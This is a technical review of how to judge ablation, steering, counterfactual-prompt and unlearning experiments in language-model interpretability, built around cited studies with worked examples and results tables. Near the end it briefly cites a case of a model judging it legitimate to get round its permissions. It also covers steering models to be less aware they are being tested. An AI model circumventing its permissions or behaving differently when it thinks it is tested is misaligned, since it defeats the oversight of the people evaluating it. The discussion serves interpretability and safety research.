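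The sports task shows why resampling can look harsher than mean ablation. When mean ablation destroys the information about the athlete, accuracy falls to 33%, which is chance for three sports. Resampling lowers accuracy to 0% because the replacement pushes the model towards a particular wrong sport.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, so these differences need not mean that some methods are worse than others. Their evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and it has a connection carrying information that it uses only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. But the connection seems essential under zero ablation,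 which deletes the information.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* defined the correct circuits for these models by zero ablation but searched for them by resampling, and none of its three search methods fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and made all three methods ablate connections, after which every method recovered the circuits perfectly. The earlier failures were false fails because the original definition included connections that a search by resampling would not be expected to find.

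In the gift-recipient task, zero ablation likewise tests for everything the model needs, including the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. For example, to find everything needed to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, a researcher should use zero ablation. A co-author replied that this was the point they had been trying to make. The two disagreed at first about mean ablation, which the reader regarded as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The co-author replied that resampling takes no more compute and biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The reader had meant resampling from every corrupted prompt, which does take more compute.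 Averaging the resulting outputs would remove the bias towards any one prompt, but it generally gives a different result from running the model once with an average activation.

"Mean ablation" is undefined until you specify the dataset to average over. A success criterion therefore has to specify which information the edit should delete and which it should leave in place. MIB fixes the counterfactual prompts in advance, so its users don't have to make this choice.

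### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ask how well a model could have performed without a given component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information the model needs, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by making the prompt look like a different one, or unlike anything in the model's training data.

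To minimise spoofing, they replace the component with the constant a* that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output when component A has the value a, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over prompts. Li and Janson usually start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

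A constant contains no information about the prompt. Any other replacement independent of the prompt, including a random one, is a mixture of constants, so it can't do better on average than a*. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

On the gift-recipient task, that extra damage made up most of the total. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Any of the older methods would therefore have overestimated the median component's importance by a factor of at least three.

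The hand-built gift-recipient circuit also looked better under optimal ablation when Li and Janson compared it with circuits optimised by a search algorithm. Under the other ablation methods, smaller optimised circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. The hand-built circuit may have seemed poor largely because the other methods' replacement values outside it gave the model misleading information.

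Optimal ablation can make a feature look less important than it is. If nine out of ten test sentences had plural subjects, the best constant would probably lie near the plural value. The model would still choose "are" almost every time, although it could no longer use the feature to distinguish singular from plural subjects. A balanced dataset reduces this risk. The method also takes a lot of compute for circuits, because each candidate circuit needs its own constants.

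### When removing a real cause changes nothing

Suppose features A and B both detect a plural subject, and the model outputs "are" if either is active. Both are active in the clean run, and neither is active in the corrupted run. The table compares this model with one that outputs "are" only if both features are active.

| Edit | Model uses "A or B" | Model uses "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the clean run | "are" remains | "are" disappears |
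| Remove B from the clean run | "are" remains | "are" disappears |
| Remove both from the clean run | "are" disappears | "are" disappears |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | "are" returns | "are" stays absent |

In the "or" model, a researcher who removes one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters. Both results are false fails if the claim is that the feature helps to cause "are", but removing A correctly refutes the claim that the model can't choose "are" without A.

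Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the breakage doesn't depend on either one alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each push a third almost to its maximum, so removing either one barely changes the third. In preemption, one rock arrives first, and the other would have broken the bottle if the first had missed. The backup heads in the gift-recipient circuit fit this second pattern. Ablation reveals the main head, but the backup's effect becomes visible only after the main head is removed.

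Mueller recommends both removing a component when it is active and activating it when it is inactive, and counting it as a cause if either edit has the expected effect. This would find both features in the "or" model. But it would also count the Pythia-70M feature that promoted plural verbs when set high, even though the model was not using that feature to track the subject. When only activation works, a safer next step is to look for a second feature and remove the two together. A large model has too many combinations to test them all, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time.

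It is unclear how often this problem arises. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Similar components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one still has a small effect.

Researchers can also miss causes by measuring only the final output. In Pythia-70M, a feature that helps continue numbered lists had seemed to have no earlier features causing it. Mueller measured the feature's activation instead of the next token and found a chain of earlier features leading to it, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of increasing sequences.

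### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer with the fall in that logit when they resampled the layer's output. They expected this ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct contribution, because it could also disrupt later layers, but in most layers the logit fell by less.

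After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the preferred answer, also reduced it less. At middle layers, these changes together account for the 70% recovery mentioned earlier. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, causes this compensation, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues warn that the model may be especially likely to compensate for the loss of important components, so a small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

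Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that this is a reaction to damage. They argue that some components oppose the signal all the time, and that ablation only releases this opposition. To test this, they put every replacement value on one scale, λ, which is +1 at the component's normal value, −1 at its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. In the example at the start of this section, 5 is +1 and 1 is −1, so zero ablation is at −1.5. Instead of removing the plural signal, it would reverse it and go past the value for the opposite answer.

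They then measured how much each later component r supports the right answer at different values of λ, and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a "counterweight", which supports the right answer more as the original signal weakens. On true-or-false questions in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at λ = +1, 0 and −1, and these lines predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

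This is good evidence for standing opposition on that task. Beyond that task, they tested only heads in the gift-recipient circuit, and seven of the ten they could examine followed the rule. They vouch for the straight line only between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can fall outside that range. Under either account of self-repair, though, the drop in performance understates the removed component's contribution. Testing several replacement values shows more than a single ablation does.

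### Steering instead of removing

Some researchers respond to redundancy by giving up single-feature ablation. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied features that distinguish the default assistant in Gemma-3-4B-IT from the characters it plays or writes about. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it. They say this is because an SAE may split one concept among several features, and because the model can recover the same information from another token.

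Danilov and colleagues therefore steered with each feature in both directions, at twice its peak activation, and examined 72 outputs per feature. Because steering adds a signal, other copies of the same information can't hide its effect. They acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range of activations and that they chose the strength by convention, to make the effects easy to judge. For this reason, they interpret the direction and consistency of an effect, but not how it varies with strength.

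Their case against ablation is plausible but weakly supported, because they report no figures from the preliminary check. Steering is also a lenient test. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of random directions met the same threshold for a consistent effect, though most of those effects fitted no clear category. Successful steering supports the claim that the features can control the model's behavior, but not that the model needs them. To show that it does, a researcher would have to remove all the features that share the concept, at every token from which the model could recover it.

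## Using counterfactual prompts as the reference

Steering can show that a feature pushes a model's behaviour in some direction, but a direction such as "more plural" is too vague to test against. A counterfactual prompt gives an exact target. A researcher changes one thing in the prompt, such as "keys" to "key", and records what the unedited model does. The internal edit then has to produce the same behaviour when the model runs on the original prompt.

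With a counterfactual prompt as the reference, the right answers come from the network's own outputs on that prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy also compares two prompts, but it takes the right answers from a causal model that the researcher wrote. Using the network's outputs extends the method to cases that no simple rule determines, such as the tone of a letter. It also makes the network's mistakes part of the target. If a model wrongly continues "The key near the cabinets" with "are", then an edit that turns "keys" into "key" should also produce "are".

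### Individual and average effects

The effect of changing a concept in one text is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average over many texts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, give definitions that amount to the following:

ICaCE(x, c → c') = f(x[c']) − f(x)

CaCE(c → c') = the average over texts x of f(x[c']) − f(x[c])

Here f(x) is the model's output on text x, and x[c'] is the text as it would have been if the concept had taken the value c'. The output is usually a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, so the effect is also a list. In the invented example below, the output is just the probability of "are".

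| Prompt | p("are") with plural subject | p("are") with singular subject | Effect of changing the prompt | Effect of the internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys near the cabinet" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| "The dogs behind the fence" | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| "The letters on the desk" | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The edit matches the average effect exactly, but it does almost nothing to the first prompt and more than twice what it should to the third. Its typical error is 0.27. A criterion based only on the average would wrongly pass this edit. Calculating the error on each prompt before averaging avoids this problem.

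Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If changing an applicant's gender raises one applicant's score by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2, the CaCE is 0, although the model uses gender in both cases. Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute values of the individual effects, which can't cancel.

### Writing the counterfactual text

You can turn "keys" into "key" by deleting one letter, but it is less obvious how a restaurant review would have read if the food had been bad. For CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, human annotators rewrote short reviews so that one of four concepts changed. Researchers then compared a model's output on the original and edited versions.

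Toker and colleagues object that a rewritten review is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written. Annotators tend to change as few words as they can, but a diner who had hated the food might have written a completely different review. Because the true effect is unknown, nobody can tell how far off the guess is.

LIBERTy (January 2026) avoids the guess by generating the texts from an explicit causal model. Each concept has an equation that computes its value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. In the dataset about job applicants, for example, gender influences education and work experience, and these influence how good the applicant is. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the values of all the concepts, a persona (background details such as the applicant's motivations) and a template (the narrative structure of a real statement).

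To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, persona and template fixed, change the value of one concept, and recompute every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then generates the statement again, always using the most probable token, so the difference between the two texts doesn't come from random sampling.

One of the other two datasets contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of violence at work. The other contains forum posts about symptoms, from which a model predicts a disease. Each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, averaging more than 300 words in length.

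Toker and colleagues used the pairs to test methods for estimating how much a concept affects a model. They scored each method in two ways:

- Error distance is the gap between the estimated and actual ICaCE, averaged over three measures of distance. A perfect method scores 0.
- Order-faithfulness compares two concept changes. It is the share of answers for which the method correctly says which change raises the answer's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

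Suppose changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30, and changing the applicant's age raises it by 0.05. A method that estimates 0.10 and 0.02 has the order right, even though both estimates are much too small. Order-faithfulness requires only the correct order, so it is useful for steering, where the strength of an edit is arbitrary.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
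|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, task-trained encoder | Finds a similar text that has the new value, judging similarity with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concepts | Finds a text whose predicted concepts are similar | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general encoder | Finds a text with a similar overall meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactual | Asks a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
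| Linear erasure | Removes linear information about the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Linear erasure, the only internal edit in the table, came last. However, its score comes from the disease dataset alone, where generated counterfactuals did about equally badly (0.67 and 0.36). Neither method ordered the effects better than chance.

An earlier study on CEBaB found the opposite ranking, with generated counterfactuals ahead of matching. Toker and colleagues explain that language models rewrite reviews much as the annotators did, so they score well on CEBaB for resembling human editors. This explanation is plausible, but LIBERTy may have a bias of its own. Matching picks its candidates from texts produced by the same causal model and GPT-4o prompts as LIBERTy's counterfactuals, which could give it an advantage it wouldn't have on real documents.

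The causal models are also simplifications, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that they describe real hiring or real nursing. They argue that this does no harm because the target is a concept's effect on the model under test, not its effect in the world. Their results show that the two can differ widely. In the nursing data, the true effect of gender on the risk of violence is 1.27 on their sensitivity scale. A small Qwen model trained on the data came close, at 1.31. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 0.59, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.23. An edit to a gender feature in the Llama model should therefore reproduce an effect of 0.23, not 1.27.

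### Holding chance fixed

Most language models generate text by sampling, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. If a researcher changes the prompt or edits the model and then samples a new response, the difference is partly due to chance.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the luck from the effect. They treat sampling as a contest in which each token's logit receives a random bonus:

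next token = the token w with the largest logit(w) + noise(w)

If the bonuses are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Ravfogel and colleagues take a sentence the model has already written, draw bonuses that would have produced it, and then run the edited model with the same bonuses.

Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 3.0 and a bonus of 0.2, and "Rome" has a logit of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.9. "Paris" is chosen because its total is higher, 3.2 to 1.9. The bonuses stay fixed, so only the edit can change the choice. If the edit raises the logit of "Rome" to 2.0, its total is 2.9 and "Paris" is still chosen. If the edit raises it to 4.0, its total is 4.9 and "Rome" is chosen instead.

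Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue the opening words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactual continuations from edited versions of the models. One edit used MEMIT, a method for rewriting individual facts in a model's weights, to change the stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Others steered the activations towards honesty, or from male towards female. Few of the sentences related to these topics, so a precise edit would have left nearly all of the continuations unchanged.

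MEMIT was the most precise, but the edited continuations still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, the share of the text that has to change to turn one into the other. Steering changed more. For instance, gender steering changed a moth's location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea. Edit distance exaggerates such effects because one different token can change the rest of a sentence. It is useful for detecting that something changed, but it is a poor measure of how much an edit changed inside the model.

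The Louvre edit also fell short on its own topic. Of 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Some of the edited sentences changed more than they should have. In one, a founding by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 became a founding by Pope Hadrian in 1108.

These results depend on the choice of the Gumbel distribution. Other sampling procedures give each token the same probability as Gumbel sampling does but produce different counterfactual sentences, and data from the model cannot show which procedure is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly because it is stable, meaning that the edit replaces a token only with one that it made more likely relative to the original token, but they acknowledge that other procedures are stable too. A success criterion that relies on counterfactual sentences should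 therefore name the sampling procedure.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that needs no sampling. It attaches the same written response to two different prompts and compares the model's next-token probabilities at every position of the response. Both prompts describe a moral dilemma and ask whether the person who wrote it is in the wrong, but one adds that the user thinks the writer is. This suggestion lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet a keyword search found that only 113 of 500 responses mentioned it. For a small Gemma model, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and at least 4 of 500 responses mentioned the suggestion.

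Im and colleagues then trained a small network to edit the residual stream at a middle layer, so that the model would respond to one prompt as it does to the other. They scored the result with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

recovery = 1 − (average divergence with the edit) / (average divergence without it)

On the DeepSeek model, recovery was 47.8%. Training the edit instead to reproduce the other prompt's activations improved the activation match but reduced recovery to 20.4%. On the Gemma model, recovery was negative. Closely matching activations therefore does not guarantee closely matching behaviour.

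A learned edit may create a route that the model never uses. To check this, Im and colleagues patched real activations from one prompt into the other at the tokens where the learned edit seemed to matter most. These were the question's tokens and "filler" tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Patching both groups gave a recovery of 19.3% on the DeepSeek model and 16.2% on the Gemma model. This is several times the recovery from patching random tokens, so these positions carry some of the suggestion's influence, but most of it remains unexplained. The experiment covers one suggestion and one set of dilemmas.

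### Using the true activation as a local reference

A feature at one point in a network may carry only part of a changed prompt's effect on the output, so a correct claim about the feature can fail if a researcher expects editing it to produce the full effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set a fairer target by patching the real activation at that point from the counterfactual prompt into the original run. A feature edit there succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the patched activation.

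They worked on the gift-recipient task in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each sentence has three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Because the researchers know these attributes, they can compute a feature for each value directly:

u(recipient is Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation overall

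An activation is then roughly the overall average plus one feature for each of the three attributes. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, the researcher subtracts one feature and adds another:

h' = h − u(recipient is Mary) + u(recipient is Alex)

Makelov and colleagues call the full set of these features a supervised feature dictionary. It shows what a good dictionary can achieve on the task, so it is a realistic standard for SAEs, which learn their features without labels.

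SAE features need not match the three attributes one to one, so the researchers let each edit remove one SAE feature and add another. They picked either the two features that brought the activation closest to the real counterfactual activation or the two whose labels best fitted the attribute.

This freedom creates a loophole. Imagine a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and word order. It would describe each sentence with a single feature, and swapping that feature would replace the whole activation. The edit would match the reference perfectly without separating the recipient from anything else. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the activation each edit removes. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the share that belongs to feature i is:

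weight of feature i = (f_i d_i)·(ĥ − b) / ‖ĥ − b‖²

A good edit matches the real activation's effect and removes little.

Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, came close to it, especially when the researchers chose features by their effect on the activation rather than by their labels. But these SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task. Standard SAEs trained on general text, which are closer to what most researchers use, did even worse. The results support the claim that an SAE can separate the attributes of a task, but they are weak evidence that a general-purpose SAE does.

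When the real activation doesn't change the most probable next token, an edit that does nothing counts as a success. This happens in the carry test when both sums have the same carry. It would be safer to separately score the cases where the real activation does change that token.

Makelov and colleagues also test whether a dictionary's reconstructions of the activations are good enough for the model to do the task. They compare average logit differences, which they note a few extreme sentences could dominate, so they check the spread and find that most sentences are close to the average. The spread is worth checking each time, because scores on individual prompts varied widely in the circuits that Miller and colleagues retested.

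Their approach also requires a researcher to know the right attributes in advance. Earlier work had identified them for the gift-recipient task, but finding them for an open-ended task could take more effort than the test itself.

### Prompting as the target for steering

The altered prompt can also contain an instruction. If telling a model to flatter the user makes it flatter the user, then steering along a "flattery" direction should perhaps do the same thing to the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested whether it does. They took a response that a model had written under such an instruction and ran it through the model twice, with and without the instruction. For each token i of the response, they then calculated:

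effect of the prompt on token i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it)

Within a response, the instruction barely changed the activations at some tokens and changed them strongly at others, such as the ends of sentences and points where the response could turn flattering. Most steering methods don't reproduce this pattern because they add the same vector at every token. Some newer methods don't either, because they adjust the strength at each token so that every activation ends up equally far along the direction.

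Heyman and Vandeputte built a replacement that learns where to steer:

h_i' = h_i + a · ReLU(w·h_i + b) · d

The ReLU term is large at tokens whose activations need strong steering and zero at other tokens. Training fits w, b and d to reproduce the activations under prompting, using only responses in which the instruction worked and the text was coherent. The target is therefore successful prompting, a higher standard than typical prompting.

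The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. A language model rated how strongly responses show a trait, out of 100, and the score is the average over three traits (evil, flattery and making things up). The researchers adjusted the strength of each method so that its text was as coherent as the text from prompting.

| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Same vector at every token, one layer, from a difference of averages | 28.9 |
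| Same vector at every token, one layer, trained to match prompted activations | 57.4 |
| Learned strength at each token, one layer | 66.8 |
| Learned strength at each token, all layers | 92.5 |
| Prompting | 91.5 |

Much of the improvement in the single-layer methods came from training on the right target, and varying the strength added another nine points. The advantage of varying the strength largely disappeared when all layers were available. A constant vector at every layer scored 95.8 on this model, though it did worse than the learned strengths on two other models.

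To decide how closely activations should match, Heyman and Vandeputte compared instructions that asked for the same trait in different words. From layer 10 onwards, their all-layer method produced activations closer to the prompted ones than an equivalent instruction did. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance for any counterfactual test, because an internal edit shouldn't have to match a prompt's activations more closely than another wording of the same prompt does.

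The comparison also showed that the single-layer methods left activations at the edited layer further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. The output alone would not have revealed this problem. The gap narrowed in later layers, as the model partly compensated for the unnatural edit.

The replacement method failed on some formatting instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting produced the right format in 85.7% of cases, and the best version of the replacement method did so in 71.9%. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly improved the match with the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce the instruction's effect. Some instructions also contain a number, and a feature that means "use sections" doesn't specify how many.

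For these instructions, training the edit on the model's output and ignoring the activations usually worked better. In the single-layer version on Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate from 47.5% to 66.1%. Im and colleagues found the same for their moral dilemmas, but the reverse for the personality traits. Neither target is better in general, so a researcher has to decide whether the claim is about the model's behaviour or about how the model produces it.

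### Testing explanations with prompt edits

Researchers can also use counterfactual prompts to test an explanation without editing any activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, a system of AI agents that does this automatically. It works in four steps:

1. The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. An investigator model reads them and picks out unexpected behaviours.
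3. An investigator agent tries to explain each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An independent judge decides how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a model kept making the same mistake in code for generating a random number. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should make the mistake less common.

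Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. If a behaviour occurs in about half of the responses, the difference in its rate between two sets of 30 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be chance.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured outcomes of the prompt edits rather than the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They showed another AI agent the transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an SAE, an activation oracle that answers questions about them, or a natural-language autoencoder that describes them in words.

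Agents with any of the tools predicted the outcomes no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output often described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour correctly, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The output almost never indicated whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

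CHIVE tests explanations from tools that could read activations but not change them. Its result therefore doesn't show that editing a feature would fail to reproduce the effect of a changed prompt, but it does show that a convincing description of what is active in a model is a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until an experiment on the prompt or the activations confirms them. They add that most behaviours in their test were simple, and the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones.

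### When the reference itself misleads

A counterfactual prompt often changes more than the researcher intended. If every plural noun in a dataset ends in "s" and no singular noun does, editing a feature for the final "s" will match the reference as closely as editing a feature for grammatical number, so a claim that the edited feature represents number would pass the test even if it were false. Pairs such as "child" and "children", or a singular noun such as "lens", would distinguish the two features.

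The opposite error can occur when one attribute influences another. In LIBERTy's job applications, changing the applicant's gender also changes their education and work experience. A feature that carries only gender can't reproduce those other changes, so it would fail against LIBERTy's counterfactual even if the claim about it is correct. It might pass against an edit that changed only the pronouns. LIBERTy's counterfactual measures the total effect of gender, while the pronoun edit measures the part that doesn't pass through other attributes. The criterion has to state which effect the feature should reproduce.

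A prompt that replaces a concept is also the wrong reference for an edit that removes it. "The sheep near the cabinet" is closer to a subject without grammatical number than "The key near the cabinet", because "sheep" can be singular or plural, but it also changes the noun. Toker and colleagues tested linear erasure only on the disease data, because a patient without a headache is easy to describe, whereas it's unclear what a job applicant without any gender or level of education would write. Where no text without the concept exists, it is better to replace the concept's value than to remove it, and to compare the result with a prompt that makes the same replacement.

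Instructions raise a further difficulty, because a model can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Suppose a researcher claims that a feature represents the language of the text so far, and uses the instruction "Answer in French" as the reference. The instruction makes the model write French before it has read any. An edit might match this behaviour by acting on whatever represents requests, which would wrongly appear to support the claim. An edit to a feature that does represent the language of the text might also fail to match the reference, because every later token can draw on the instruction at every layer, while the edit is made at only one. A prompt containing French text would be a better reference for this claim.

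For some claims, nobody knows how to write a clean counterfactual. Karvonen and colleagues cite a recent safety assessment's claim that a model considered it legitimate to get round its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it considered doing so illegitimate, and no single phrase in the prompt determines what it thought. Anthropic's 2025 system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 describe a similar case, in which researchers steered the models to make them less aware that they were being tested. It is hard to write a prompt that turns a test into real use and changes nothing else, so researchers have no direct record of how a successfully steered model should behave.

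In such cases, several imperfect counterfactuals are better than one if their flaws differ. A researcher could state that the scenario is real, remove details that look artificial, or start from a real user's request and turn it into a test. If the edit reproduces the effects that these changes share, it is less likely to be copying the side effects of any one of them.

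## Using fine-tuned or retrained models as the reference

An edit that is supposed to remove a model's knowledge of Korean should make the model behave as if it had never learned Korean. To find out how such a model would behave, a researcher has to train the same architecture on the same data with the Korean text left out, then use the result as the reference model. Prompting the original model to ignore its Korean can't provide this reference, because the model still knows the language.

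Researchers compare edited models with trained ones for three purposes, which are easy to confuse. The examples in the table assume that a set of features carries a model's knowledge of Korean.

| Purpose of the trained model | Example | What it tells the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| To show absence | A model trained on everything except Korean | How the original model should behave without the features |
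| To show presence | An English-only model fine-tuned on Korean | How the English-only model should behave with the features added |
| To compete with the edit | The same fine-tuned model, scored on the quality of its Korean | Whether the edit works as well as fine-tuning |

Only the first two define correct behaviour. In a competition, such as the benchmark AxBench, fine-tuning is a rival method and an outside score determines the winner. A steered model that wrote better Korean than the fine-tuned model would win, but it would fail the presence standard because it exceeded the behaviour predicted by the reference.

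The best evidence on reference models comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Unlearning methods edit weights rather than activations, so only some of the findings apply to ablation and steering.

### What carries over from unlearning

In the strict sense of the term, a researcher names a set of training data to forget, and the target is a model retrained from scratch on everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should refer only to this goal. They require that

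distance(edited models, retrained models) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance. Both sides are distributions of models, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give different results.

Their main argument applies to any kind of removal. Many evaluations count a method as successful if the model stops giving the right answers. But a retrained model may still get some answers partly right, because it can infer them from other information it learned in training. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such an evaluation, yet behaves less like the retrained model than one that makes reasonable guesses.

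By their definition, ablating a feature during a run isn't unlearning, because the weights still hold whatever they held before. That is correct, but a researcher who ablates a feature usually makes a different claim, that the model behaves as if it lacked the knowledge while the feature is ablated. A retrained model is a suitable reference for that claim too. Ablation studies can therefore use the findings about how to question the model, how much retrained models differ from one another, and what a comparison of outputs can miss, since these don't depend on how the model was edited. Findings about knowledge left in the weights matter only if the researcher claims to have erased it. The knowledge is bound to return when the ablation is switched off, so its return isn't evidence against the claim about behavior.

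A retrained reference also requires a definite set of data to leave out. Yoon and colleagues point out that the term "harmful behaviour" does not specify that set. Somebody has to decide whether a model should lose only instructions for making bombs or also the chemistry behind them. The same difficulty arises in removing a model's awareness that it is being tested, because even with unlimited computing power, nobody would know which documents to leave out.

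### Same outputs, different models

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that matches the retrained reference has actually lost the targeted ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They call the bilingual model the "reference model" because it is the starting point, and the English-only model the "oracle", but it is the oracle that serves as the reference in a success criterion.

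They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The KL divergence between the two models fell close to zero, so judging by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. After that, they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared them at the rate where each learned fastest. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it.

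Lee and colleagues also trained a third, randomly initialised model to copy the oracle in the same way, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. The oracle's outputs had therefore not passed on any Korean, and the hidden ability must have come from the bilingual model's original weights. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

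This suggested a remedy. If a fresh network copies a model that has merely suppressed an ability, it picks up the behaviour and leaves most of the hidden ability behind. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version, in which they mixed random noise N into the weights θ of the suppressed model before the copying began:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

A larger α slowed relearning, but the copying required more compute. At the strongest setting, the new model resisted relearning as well as the retrained oracle while using 60–80% as much compute. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in the larger Gemma-2-2B, but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 5%.

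Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, explain how two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. Suppose a model's output is w·h(x), where h(x) is its last activation on input x. One training step on input x₁ changes w by a multiple of h(x₁), so the output on another input x₂ changes in proportion to h(x₁)·h(x₂). That dot product can differ between two models even when their outputs agree:

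- Model A has h(x₁) = (1, 0), h(x₂) = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1).
- Model B has h(x₁) = h(x₂) = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0).

Both models output 1 on both inputs. If a training step on x₁ lowers each model's output for that input to 0.5, model A still outputs 1 on x₂, while model B outputs 0.5. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the models' outputs stay equal after every such step only if all these dot products match. The proof shows how training can reveal a hidden difference between models, but it doesn't fully explain Lee and colleagues' result, because it covers updates to the last layer and they fine-tuned whole models.

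Researchers can run a similar test on an ablation without a retrained model. They often use a probe, a classifier trained on activations, to find a direction. They then ablate that direction and take a small drop in performance as a sign that the model doesn't use the information the probe detected. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, even when the ablation had deleted all the directions the first probe relied on. The ablation had not removed the information, so its effect on performance could not show whether the model needed it.

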